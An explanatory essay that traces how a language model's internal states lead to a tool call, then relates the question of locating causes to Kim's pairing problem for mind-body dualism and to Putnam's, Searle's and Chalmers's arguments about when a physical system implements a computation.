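# What links an AI system's internal states to the hardware and outputs they control

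## From weights and chips to a tool call

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. When the model runs, it uses the weights to turn its input into long lists of other numbers, called internal states, and computes an output from the last of these. Companies connect models to other software, so that an output can cause that software to send an email, issue a refund or move a robot arm. People who want to predict or correct these actions need to know which internal state led to which action, and what would make a claim that one led to the other true.

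### One request, step by step

The request "What is the weather in Tokyo?" is simple enough to follow from end to end. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this request to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion weights. The prompt also listed tools the model could call, including `get_weather` and `search`.

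Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up one row in a table of weights. The row is a vector, a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. This vector becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

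A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each attention head at position $i$ computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of weights, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head works out these shares by comparing the vectors at the two positions. In this way "weather" and "Tokyo" can both affect the vector at the end of the prompt. The second addition comes from a feed-forward block, which treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix.

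All the numbers computed along the way are internal states, which researchers also call activations or hidden states. A single entry of the residual stream need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole vector space, along with the matrices that read and write its vectors, would not change the model's behavior. Individual numbers inside a feed-forward block are more likely to have a meaning of their own, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

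After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more weight matrix and obtains a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

The surrounding software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again to produce the next one.

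In some models, a single logit shows whether a tool call is coming. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, opens each call with a special token. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, and kept the pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. The special token's average logit in Qwen3-8B was 32.28 after verbs such as "write" and 25.11 after verbs such as "discuss". If all other logits are equal, a gap of that size multiplies the token's odds by more than a thousand.

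Wu and colleagues instead used a prompt that already contained the opening of a tool call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model only had to complete it. For the Tokyo request, Gemma 3 4B chose the weather tool and supplied "Tokyo" as the input. Even this short call took several tokens. Four of the fifteen tools listed had names beginning with "get", so the first token could have begun a request for weather, news, a stock price or directions. The phrase "the state behind the call" is therefore ambiguous, because the states that led to "get" and "weather" arose at different positions, in successive steps of the computation.

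So far the model has produced only text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into an action. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness finds the tool call in the response, extracts the name and arguments, and runs the matching function, which here contacts a weather service over the internet. It then sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far, and repeats the cycle until a response contains no tool call. In an example from Anthropic, the tool returns "59°F (15°C), mostly cloudy" for San Francisco, and Claude uses this to suggest a light jacket.

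The same tokens would have no effect on a weather service unless a program parsed them. A faulty harness could also look up Kyoto when the model had written Tokyo.

### Standing weights and passing states

Every user's request passes through the same weights, and the Tokyo request doesn't change them. Serving software copies the weights into the graphics chips' memory before it handles any requests, as *Oneiros* (2025), a paper on memory management, describes. An internal state occurs in a single run, such as the residual stream at layer 20 at the last token of this prompt. If a user asked for news instead of weather, the states would be different but the weights would be the same.

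A server usually processes many requests at once. Each active request has its own store of keys and values, which are vectors that the attention heads compute from earlier tokens and need again for later ones. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes how this store grows with every token. Some systems keep the store and reuse it for another request that begins with the same text. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) surveys this practice. A state can therefore outlast the request that produced it, though it still came from one particular computation.

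Weights and internal states are both stored as numbers in chip memory. *All About Transformer Inference* explains that for each matrix multiplication, a chip reads weights and a batch of states from its memory and writes the result back. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the numbers for a single request may be spread across many.

### Links to hardware, to weights and to output

The claim that an internal state caused a tool call can involve three separate links, and an investigator can be wrong about any one of them and right about the others.

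The link from state to hardware concerns which memory cells and circuits carried the state. Suppose an engineer inspects the chip that served the Tokyo request and finds a vector typical of weather questions. If the same batch contained another user's question about the weather in Oslo, the vector may belong to that question instead. Matching the chip, the moment and the topic is therefore not enough to identify the state that belongs to the Tokyo request.

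The link from state to weights concerns how training shaped the state. Weights and input jointly produce every state, so an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of the other. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues wrote the start of a tool call into the prompt. The model's weights affected which tool it named much more than whether a call appeared. Someone who saw only the outputs might wrongly conclude that training had given these models a strong tendency to call tools.

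The link from state to output concerns which internal state, if any, led to a given token or action. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bad outputs that could easily be mistaken for signs of a fault in the model's weights or internal states. In August and September 2025, some Claude users found Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic traced the odd characters to a server misconfiguration that sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A separate compiler bug affected the step that selects the most probable tokens, and could drop the one with the highest probability. With that bug, an ordinary internal state could precede a bad token, and a study of the state alone would probably have missed the fault. The bug was also hard to catch because its appearance depended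 on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Because the residual stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into direct contributions from every attention head and feed-forward block. This helps find components to examine, but a component with a small direct contribution can still be important. For example, an early head may add almost nothing directly to the logit for "weather" but change what twenty later layers compute.

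### Carrying information, being able to produce an effect, and having produced it

Even when the hardware and weights are settled, claims about how internal states relate to outputs vary in strength, and papers do not always distinguish the stronger from the weaker.

The weakest claim is that a state carries information about an effect. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off internal states without changing them, or with a simpler comparison. Wu and colleagues averaged the states from a few example requests per tool and matched each new request to the nearest average. On a public benchmark of function calls, this identified the right tool 75% of the time in the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has no instruction training. The model itself wrote the correct tool name 3% of the time. Supplying the start of the call did not fix this, so the format does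 not seem to be the problem. A separate text encoder that saw only the user's request reached 81% on a smaller sample. Much of what the researchers could read from the model's states may therefore have been the topic of the request, which is little evidence about any call the model was about to make.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* states that "Decodability is a property of a reader". Being able to decode information from a model's internal states does not show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features from the internal states and measured how often the output changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

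That experiment already tests the stronger claim that altering a state can produce or prevent an effect. In an intervention, a researcher sets part of the system, such as the internal state at one layer, to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. If the output differs from that of an otherwise identical run, the intervention caused the difference.

Wu and colleagues intervened on the Tokyo request by adding a vector that pointed from the weather tool towards the search tool, and Gemma 3 4B then called `search` with "weather in Tokyo" as the query. This is good evidence that a change at that place can redirect the call, but weaker evidence about how the model chooses a tool without intervention, because an artificial change can be much larger than any natural one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the sizes of artificial and natural changes for two combinations of model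 and task in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change at the same place, and vectors of natural size had little effect. Two settings are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an intervention can succeed without recreating the state the model ordinarily reaches.

The strongest claim is that a state did produce the effect in this run. Philosophers and computer scientists call this actual causation. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which sets three conditions for a state to be an actual cause of the call to `get_weather`. First, both the state and the call must have occurred. Second, some other value of the state would have prevented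 the call, possibly with certain other parts of the system held at their actual values. Third, the cause must be minimal, meaning that every part of it is needed to meet the first two conditions.

The provision about holding other parts fixed deals with backups. Suppose one attention head raises the score of "weather", and a second head does so only when the first is inactive. If an experimenter silences the first head, the second takes over and the call still goes out, so by this simple test the first head has no role. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows the experimenter to hold the second head at its actual, inactive value. Silencing the first head then stops the call, so the first head counts as a cause, which seems right for this run.

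Two outputs of the same system can also have different causes at the same moment. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) uses a related, probability-based definition of causation to analyse a simulated agent with two sensors, four internal nodes and two motors. At one time step, one sensor and one internal node together caused the first motor to be off. Another internal node was active, but it was part of the cause of only the second motor's state.

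The search experiment cannot show what produced the original weather call in the Tokyo request, because the added vector was absent from that run. To find out, an investigator would have to reconstruct the run with the same input and random draws, change the candidate state from its actual value, and check whether the call still appeared. The result would also depend on how the investigator had divided the network into parts.

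Even if all of this goes well, there is a further difficulty. Suppose two servers with the same weights receive the Tokyo request at the same time, pass through numerically identical states and send two identical calls. It seems obvious that each server's state caused that server's call, and the obvious reason is that each state is in its own machine and physically connected to its own output. But requests that share a chip also share much of its circuitry, and one request may be spread over many chips. Is physical location or connection enough to determine which state caused which effect, or is something else needed?

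## Philosophical arguments on whether location can link a cause to its effect

Philosophers of mind have argued about a version of this question since the seventeenth century. René Descartes held that minds and bodies are two kinds of substance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* summarises his view, bodies take up space and cannot think, while minds think and take up no space. He also believed that each affects the other, a combination now called interactionism. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how a purely thinking substance could move a body.

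Her question raised a doubt about interaction but did not show that it was impossible. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to show this with an argument he called the pairing problem. Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, considers it the best version of the old objection.

### Two guns and two deaths

In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim introduces the pairing problem with an example in which two guns, A and B, fire at the same moment and two people, Adam and Bob, die at the same moment. The problem is to explain what makes A's shot the cause of Adam's death and B's shot the cause of Bob's, and not the other way around. If the guns and the wounds are exactly alike, nothing about either shot taken by itself explains this. In a passage quoted in *Kim's Pairing Problem and the Viability of Substance Dualism* (Vaught, 2008), Kim looks for a relation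 that holds between A's firing and Adam's death, and between B's firing and Bob's, but not across the pairs. Distance and direction provide one, because gun A was close enough to Adam and pointed at him, and gun B was not.

Kim argues that following each bullet from the barrel to the body still relies on spatial relations to pair cause with effect. A causal chain consists of smaller causes and effects, so the same pairing question comes up at every link. The chain helps only if each link joins events that are next to each other in space and time, a condition Kim takes from David Hume.

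Kim then replaces the guns with souls. Two immaterial minds perform the same mental act at the same time, such as willing a hand to rise, and a material object then changes. Spatial relations cannot identify which mind caused the change, because neither mind can be nearer to the object or point towards it, and no path through space connects either mind to it. Kim also considers psychological relations, such as a mind's thinking of one object and not another. According to Vaught, Kim rejects these because any account of how a mind picks out a particular object has to rely on causation or location again.

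Being immaterial makes it difficult to link a cause to its effect only because immaterial things have no location. Speaks (2006) points out in *Arguments against dualism* that the same problem would arise between two souls, or if brains affected minds but minds never affected brains.

Kim leaves some of his assumptions unstated. Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?* (2018), sets out the argument in this order:

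1. If two things differ in what they can cause, they do so at least partly because they differ in their intrinsic properties or in their relations to the things they affect.
2. If interactionism is true, two minds that are alike in themselves can differ in their power to affect two brains that are alike in themselves.
3. If interactionism is true, minds have no relations to their brains that could account for this difference.
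4. Therefore interactionism is false.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of what else exists, such as its mass. Shiller calls the first premise the causal accountability principle. The second premise covers cases such as that of a person who has a perfect duplicate in a distant part of the universe. When the person here decides to fetch a cup of tea, the decision sends the body here to the kitchen but has no power over the duplicate's body.

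Kim treats the accountability principle as a necessary truth. Shiller doubts that anyone can establish such truths firmly enough to refute a view that may have better support. In his weaker version, a theory becomes less plausible the more differences in causal power it leaves unexplained. The argument then supports only the conclusion that interactionism is implausible, but it no longer depends on ruling out unexplained causation altogether.

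### From a brain to particular neurons

Even if a mind were somehow tied to the right brain, it would still have to select the right neurons within it. To lift a cup of tea, it would have to excite some neurons and leave others alone, then affect a different set a moment later. Shiller calls the task of explaining how it could do this the neural discernment problem.

The task is hard because neurons resemble one another. Neurons in the motor cortex that control the feet have no systematic intrinsic differences from those that control the hands. Shiller quotes the neurologist Marsel Mesulam, who attributes the different roles of neurons to their inputs, their outputs and the networks between them. Neurons do vary in size, branching and chemistry, but Shiller argues that these differences do not match the distinctions a mind would need to make. Even if a few neurons were special, they would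 probably consist of the same parts as the rest, and the same problem would arise for the ion channels that open and close when a neuron fires.

A mind also could not activate one small area and let the brain do the rest. People don't consciously choose how far to contract each muscle when they pick up a cup, so the brain presumably works out most of the movement. It needs information about the goal to do this, including unusual choices such as extending a finger or spilling a little tea on purpose. Shiller argues that a few dozen neurons could not represent all that information, and that the neurons behind an action are not confined to one place.

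### Giving the mind a location

The assumption that minds have no location supports the third premise. The most direct reply to Kim is to deny this assumption, and Shiller cites Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn among the philosophers who question it. If each mind is where its brain is, spatial relations can pair minds with brains much as they pair guns with victims. Kim asks in reply where exactly the mind is, why it would not count as a material object, and what would happen if two minds overlapped the same brain. Shiller thinks these questions are difficult but are not an argument. He accepts that location could solve Kim's original problem, as long as no two minds share the same relations to a brain.

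Overlap in location helps much less with neurons. A mind that filled the whole brain would overlap the neurons for raising a hand and the neurons for stamping a foot equally, so overlap would not explain why a decision to raise the hand affects only the first group. The mind would have to overlap exactly the neurons it influences. Because those neurons lie scattered among others, its shape would be extremely contorted and would have to change whenever the person decided to do something else. Shiller argues that this fits badly with how people understand their own minds and with what science has found about basic natural processes, but does not claim that it is impossible.

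Something would also have to explain why the mind changes shape, such as why deciding to raise a hand would make it spread over the right part of the premotor cortex. Psychological laws relate decisions to beliefs and desires, not to the positions of neurons. Those positions also differ between brains, so a law that gave the right shape for one person would give the wrong shape for another unless it accounted for each brain's layout. Such a law would already have to distinguish neurons by what they do, which depends mostly on their connections, so the mind's shape would add little to the explanation.

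Shiller's other objection is that if shape determines which neurons a mind affects, a decision to raise a hand works because the mind has a certain shape, regardless of what the decision is about or how it feels. Many people become interactionists because they reject epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have no physical effects, but this result comes close to epiphenomenalism. Shiller considers the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's suggestion that pain leads people to avoid it simply because of how it feels. A feeling can change behavior only through particular neurons, and how pain feels has no bearing on where those neurons are, so a pleasure that gave the mind the same shape would cause the same avoidance.

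This objection is less convincing than the one about changing shapes. Causes often work through properties of another kind. A driver's decision to brake stops the car through friction, but the decision is still relevant. An interactionist could say something similar if a reliable law made the mind's shape depend on the content of its decisions. Shiller anticipates this and replies that the mental properties would still be irrelevant as mental properties, but it is unclear how many ordinary causes would count as relevant by that standard. The stronger objection is that, without such a law, decisions would produce suitable actions only by coincidence.

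Some worries about content also remain if the mind is treated as wholly physical. Kim (2000) ends *How can my mind move my Limbs?* with a dilemma: mental phenomena cannot cause anything if they cannot be reduced to physical ones, but reducing them casts doubt on whether they exist. Crane (2025) rejects the second half in *The Mind-Body Problem*, since identifying water with H₂O does not imply that there is no water.

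### Relations other than location

An interactionist can also challenge the third premise without putting minds in space. In his replies to Elisabeth, Descartes spoke of a union between mind and body. Kim objected that the word "united" only names the mystery. McKay, in *Problems with the "Problems" with Psychophysical Causation* (2019), answers that the relation may be basic, meaning that no simpler relations explain it. Contiguity can be analysed in terms of distance and direction, but the analysis of spatial relations also has to stop somewhere. McKay sees no reason to reject an unanalysed relation for souls if one is acceptable for bullets.

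McKay is right that a relation can be intelligible without being analysable. But people can detect a spatial relation independently of the effect it helps explain. A detective can measure where a gun was pointing without knowing who died, then use the measurement to work out who shot whom. Nobody has described a way to detect a union of mind and body except by observing which body the mind moves, so an explanation that cites the union can't be checked separately from the effect it is supposed to explain.

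*Circumnavigating the causal pairing problem with hylomorphism and the integrated information theory* (Owen, 2021) uses a basic principle of hylomorphism to explain causal pairing. Hylomorphism, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that the soul is the form of the body's matter and organizes that matter into one living thing. If a soul is the form of one particular body, its relation to that body doesn't depend on what it causes, and it could not have been a separate thing that happened to be attached to that body rather than another. Owen suggests that integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, could account for pairing in the same way.

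That would answer Kim, provided that the form can also be a cause. It would not answer Shiller if the form covered only the body as a whole, because such a form would not distinguish one group of neurons from another. A form that included the arrangement of the neurons might distinguish them, but then much of the selection would depend on the arrangement.

Vaught looks for a counterexample in physics. In experiments, measurements on two widely separated entangled particles give correlated results. Vaught argues that this is causation in which the particles' positions do not determine which particle is paired with which, and that it is a small further step to a cause with no position at all. Speaks mentions the same experiments more cautiously, as action at a distance on some views of quantum mechanics. Even if the correlations are causal, the further step seems larger than Vaught suggests.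 Entangled particles share a history of interaction that other particles lack, and this history is a non-causal difference of the kind the accountability principle requires. The example may show that present location is not the only possible pairing relation, but it does not provide such a relation for souls.

Shiller accepts union more readily than Kim does, allowing that it could pair a mind with a brain even if nobody understands it well. He objects that a single simple union would not be enough. A mind would need either many unions with many groups of neurons or one union complex enough to produce different effects as its states changed. These unions would also have to form while the brain was developing, when neurons are no easier to tell apart than in an adult. The discernment problem would therefore also arise for whatever process joined a mental state to the right neurons.

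### Matching properties

Another reply rejects the second premise by suggesting that no two minds that control different bodies are exactly alike, and that each mind affects only the brain whose properties match its own. Shiller attributes versions of this reply to David Jehle and to Bradford Saad's *Interactionism, haecceities, and the pairing argument*. A haecceity is a thing's property of being that very thing, which even a perfect duplicate would lack.

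It would be odd if minds and brains matched by chance. A brain might instead produce a mind with properties that suit that brain, an idea that Shiller calls the kindling hypothesis. Bailey, Rasmussen and Van Horn suggest a version in which a mind continues to affect a brain because that brain produced it. Shiller prefers a version based on properties that the mind still has, on the grounds that purely historical properties, such as having been produced by a particular brain, have no known role in causation, though quantum entanglement may be an exception.

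Kindling gives a reasonable answer to Kim because it requires only one match per mind. Shiller estimates that matching mental states to groups of neurons would require tens or hundreds of thousands of matches. A single act of creation could not plausibly produce them all. And if groups of neurons differ mainly in the connections they will eventually have, nothing earlier in development gives each group its own matching property.

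### Causation without a pairing relation

The remaining reply is to reject the accountability principle. Shiller lists Paul Audi, Alvin Plantinga, and Bailey, Rasmussen and Van Horn among its critics. They argue that one thing may cause another without any further difference to explain why it caused that effect rather than a similar one.

Cases involving chance give some support to this position. Suppose that two identical devices stand at equal distances from a lamp, that each has a 50% chance of lighting it, and that nothing observable passes between them and the lamp. If the lamp lights, perhaps only one device lit it, even though no difference in distance, direction or anything else determines which one. Saad (2017) acknowledges that critics have used indeterministic causation against the claim that every cause needs a pairing relation, and offers two revisions of the pairing argument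 to meet the objection.

Shiller's version avoids this objection differently, by referring to causal powers. Both devices have the same power to light the lamp, so there is no difference in power to explain, and chance affects only which of them exercises it. By contrast, a person's decisions move the same body day after day, and this consistency is evidence that something explains it. If nothing did, the mind might just as easily control one body today and another tomorrow. The problem is worse for neurons, because each kind of decision would need an unexplained link to thousands of cells. Decisions might still cause actions, but nothing would explain why deciding to raise an arm raises the arm instead of making a foot stamp.

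Interactionists have a less demanding option, in which the brain determines which neurons an experience affects. Suppose a law gave every experience the same physical effects as the brain state that directly produced it. That brain state is already connected to particular neurons, so the experience would affect those neurons without needing a shape or a union of its own. The disadvantage is that each effect would then have two sufficient causes, so the brain state would have produced it even without the experience.

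### Similar units in a computer

Kim's and Shiller's arguments concern immaterial minds, so they do not show that an AI model's internal states cannot cause anything. Those states are physical states of chips, with locations and with circuits leading to their outputs. A narrower point does carry over by analogy, which is that where many units are alike, being in the right region does not determine which of them a state acts on, and connections matter more. Evidence for this point has to come from the design of the machines, because an argument about souls and neurons is not evidence about how computers operate.

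The two servers that received the same Tokyo request resemble Kim's two guns. In the server case, location is a good guide to which state caused which call, because the path from each state to its output stays within one server.

Location works less well as a link when one chip handles the Tokyo request in the same batch as the question about Oslo. The Oslo numbers may be closer than the Tokyo numbers to where the chip will write the next Tokyo result. The program keeps the requests separate by reading from certain addresses and writing to certain others.

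The network's own units are a closer parallel to neurons. Every unit in a feed-forward block applies the same nonlinear function, and units differ in the weights that link them to the residual stream. If an engineer shuffled the units and moved their weights with them, the block would compute the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. In an ordinary transformer, a unit's role therefore does not depend on its place in the list, although researchers have trained some networks so that nearby units do similar work.

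A wire is a connection, but it also has a location, and a signal travels along it through neighbouring places, as Kim's condition on causal chains requires. Descriptions of location such as "on this chip" or "in this layer" are too coarse to link a cause to its effect. An investigator would need to know the wiring and also which data went where and when, since the same wires may carry numbers for Tokyo at one moment and for Oslo at the next.

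A complete record of the connections would still leave many possible causes for a particular tool call. When a model calls a weather tool for Tokyo, attention provides a path to that call from the description of an unused tool as well as from the word "Tokyo". A path shows only that a state could have affected the output. Before tracing one, an investigator must also decide which voltages on the chip count as which numbers in the model, and the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle thought there were far too many ways to do this.

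## Philosophical arguments on when a machine carries out a computation

A graphics chip contains transistors at voltages that engineers treat as numbers, such as logits. Philosophers use the term "implementation" for the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. Claims about an AI system's internal states depend on this relation. For example, "the residual stream at layer 20 caused the call" is a claim about a chip only if something on the chip counts as the residual stream at layer 20.

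### Matching states in order

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, Putnam held in the 1960s that a system performs a computation if its physical states map to the computation's states and follow one another in the matching order. If the computation goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the system must go from a physical state that maps to $s_1$ to one that maps to $s_2$. Philosophers now call this early, undemanding proposal the simple mapping account. It allows many physical states to map to the same computational state, which is reasonable because two transistors that both store a 1 are rarely at exactly the same voltage.

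Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. The argument requires only that the object never be in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam thought ordinary objects meet this condition because light and gravity reach them from surroundings that keep changing. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes and analyses the argument.

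Suppose an automaton cycles through three states, READ, CALL and REPORT, like a very crude harness. Suppose also that we observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:06. Let $r_1$ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, $r_2$ the set for the second, and so on. These sets do not overlap, because the rock never repeats a state. We can then define READ as "$r_1$ or $r_4$", CALL as "$r_2$ or $r_5$" and REPORT as "$r_3$ or $r_6$".

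| Minute starting | Rock's state | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $r_1$ | READ | READ |
| 12:01 | $r_2$ | CALL | REPORT |
| 12:02 | $r_3$ | REPORT | CALL |
| 12:03 | $r_4$ | READ | READ |
| 12:04 | $r_5$ | CALL | REPORT |
| 12:05 | $r_6$ | REPORT | CALL |

The rock runs the loop twice under the first mapping, but under the second it implements a different automaton during the same six minutes, one that reports before it calls. The method works for any number of states.

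Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that a nearby wall was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation, for example one that required causal relations among the program's states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thought a deeper problem would remain because, in his view, 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass and exist only relative to someone who treats physical things as 0s and 1s.

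If any mapping from physical states to computational states is good enough, then a report that a chip passed through a "weather" state before it called a weather tool would be true but worthless, because one could truthfully say the same of the shelf under the server.

### States that did not occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only one history of the automaton, while the automaton's rule covers every history it could have. The rule requires REPORT to follow CALL whenever CALL occurs. Nothing about the rock makes $r_3$ follow $r_2$ whenever $r_2$ occurs. If someone had moved the rock into the shade at 12:02, it might have entered a state outside all six sets. And if the loop also had an ERROR state that led to REPORT but that this run never reached, no state of the rock would correspond to it.

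Chalmers therefore requires a mapping to cover every transition in the automaton's rule. If the system were in a physical state that matches the transition's first state, however it got there, that physical state would have to cause the system to enter one that matches the next state. The philosopher Jack Copeland similarly objects that people can write down a mapping like Putnam's only after they know what the rock did. An engineer's mapping from voltages to numbers is fixed in advance, so the engineer can use it to predict what the chip will do next.

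Chalmers then shows that even under this stricter test, a rock or any other object implements every automaton without inputs if it has a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably steps through a series of states, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial positions provide physical states to match ERROR and any other states the run leaves out.

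Mapping a system's physical states onto an automaton's states is harder when the automaton takes inputs, because it must react differently to different inputs. Putnam accepted that a rock could not do this, and argued only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping again covers only the inputs that actually arrived, but finds that it works if the system keeps a record of all its past inputs. Each possible input history then leaves the system in a different physical state, which can be mapped to whatever state the automaton would have reached.

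Oddly, a device that prints 0 whatever number it receives also implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime before printing 0, provided the device has a dial and a record of its inputs. By the same reasoning, two language models that always gave the same answers could count as running the same algorithm, so there would be nothing to discover about how either one reached its answers.

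Chalmers concludes that the mistake is to treat the state of a computation as having no parts. He proposes the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$. Its rule gives the next value of each part, which can depend on the other parts and on the input. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and the transitions must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

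This blocks the trick with the record. Suppose a system has three regions and each adds the latest input to a record of its own. The next state of the first region then depends only on that region and the input, while the automaton will almost always require it to depend on the other two as well. The regions could meet this requirement only if each copied the full contents of all three at every step. The records would triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, times as long as at the start, which is more than any realistic object could hold. Chalmers still thinks such a system should not count as carrying out the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but does not work out the details.

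Chalmers also worries that requiring each part of a computation to occupy a separate physical region may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it, so a part of the computation may have no fixed location. He suggests handling this in two steps: the hardware implements a larger automaton that includes the pointers, and a mathematical relation links that automaton to the original one. Some requirement like separate regions is still needed to keep the parts distinct, even though a part can move. If any feature of the whole system could count as a part, almost any physical system could again be said to implement almost any computation.

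Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply a version of Chalmers's idea to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They require that changing part of the network has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm. They still need to limit the mapping between the network and the algorithm, because a theorem shows that without limits almost any network can be matched to any algorithm.

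Some philosophers doubt that states which never occur should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop argues that over a finite time every open system at least implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the series of states it goes through on one input. Chalmers agrees that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace is enough for computation. This question is hard for theories of the mind because it is puzzling how something that never happens could affect a person's experience. It is easier when asking what caused a tool call, because Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation depends on what would have happened if the state had been different, which a trace does not show.

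A requirement that Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024 also excludes the rock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require all the physical states that map to one computational state to be equally informative about the course of the computation. The mapping in the example above fails this requirement. Both $r_1$ and $r_4$ count as READ, but someone who learned that the rock was in $r_4$ would also know that it had already been around the loop once, which they could not tell from READ alone.

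### Parts that have functions

Piccinini is also the main proponent of the mechanistic account, which holds that a computer differs from a rock because of what its parts are for. Fuentes explains this view in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*. A mechanism is a system whose parts interact to produce some phenomenon. It computes if its function is to process things according to a rule, and if those things could be made of any material with enough distinguishable states. A mousetrap can be built in many ways but always has to act on a mouse, so it does not compute. A device that raises one number to the power of another can use voltages, cogs or water.

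In the narrow sense of "function" used here, a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because only the pumping regularly helps the animal survive. A rock's parts have no function of processing anything.

On this account, an investigator explains a computation by breaking the machine down into its parts. A chip that multiplies matrices contains circuits that multiply and add numbers. These circuits are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. According to Fuentes, every step in the computational description must match something that happens in the physical system. This requirement would rule out the device that always prints 0, because none of its parts tests for divisors.

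The mechanistic account also explains how a computation can go wrong. It implies that Anthropic's servers computed the intended function incorrectly when the compiler bug dropped the most probable token. This is closer to how engineers describe a bug than saying that the servers correctly computed a slightly different function, which would follow if a computation were whatever causal process the hardware goes through.

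Fuentes lists several objections, including Corey Maley's argument that a cylinder lock might count as a computer because it responds only to the pattern of a key. Dimitri Coelho Mollo argues that a mechanism shows how a machine physically carries out a computation but not which computation it is. Fuentes replies that logic gates are real parts of mechanisms even when they are described generally enough to fit many materials.

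Functions are harder to assign inside a trained network than on a chip, because engineers designed the chip's multipliers but nobody designed the individual units in a feed-forward block. On the definition that Fuentes takes from Piccinini, a part has a function only if its activity regularly contributes to the goals of organisms. A unit that helps a model pick the right city could qualify because it helps users, but a unit that makes the model send unwanted emails probably would not, even though an investigator would most want to find that one. The mechanistic account therefore seems better suited to deciding whether hardware computes, or has malfunctioned, than to finding causes inside a trained model.

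### One device, two logical functions

Even a simple device with a clear purpose can fit two computational descriptions. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
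| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A device that outputs a high voltage when both of its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise, is an AND gate if high voltage counts as 1. If high voltage counts as 0, the same device is an OR gate, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Searle cites the philosopher Ned Block's remark that engineers assign 1 to a voltage only by convention.

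Chalmers's conditions do not favour either reading, because both assign one physical region to each input and output, and both are correct for every combination of inputs. Taking the device apart does not settle the choice either, since the transistors are the same under both readings. Shagrir argues more generally that, even on Chalmers's theory, one physical system could implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that systems implement more than one automaton, and thinks this is harmless as long as each description is objectively true or false.

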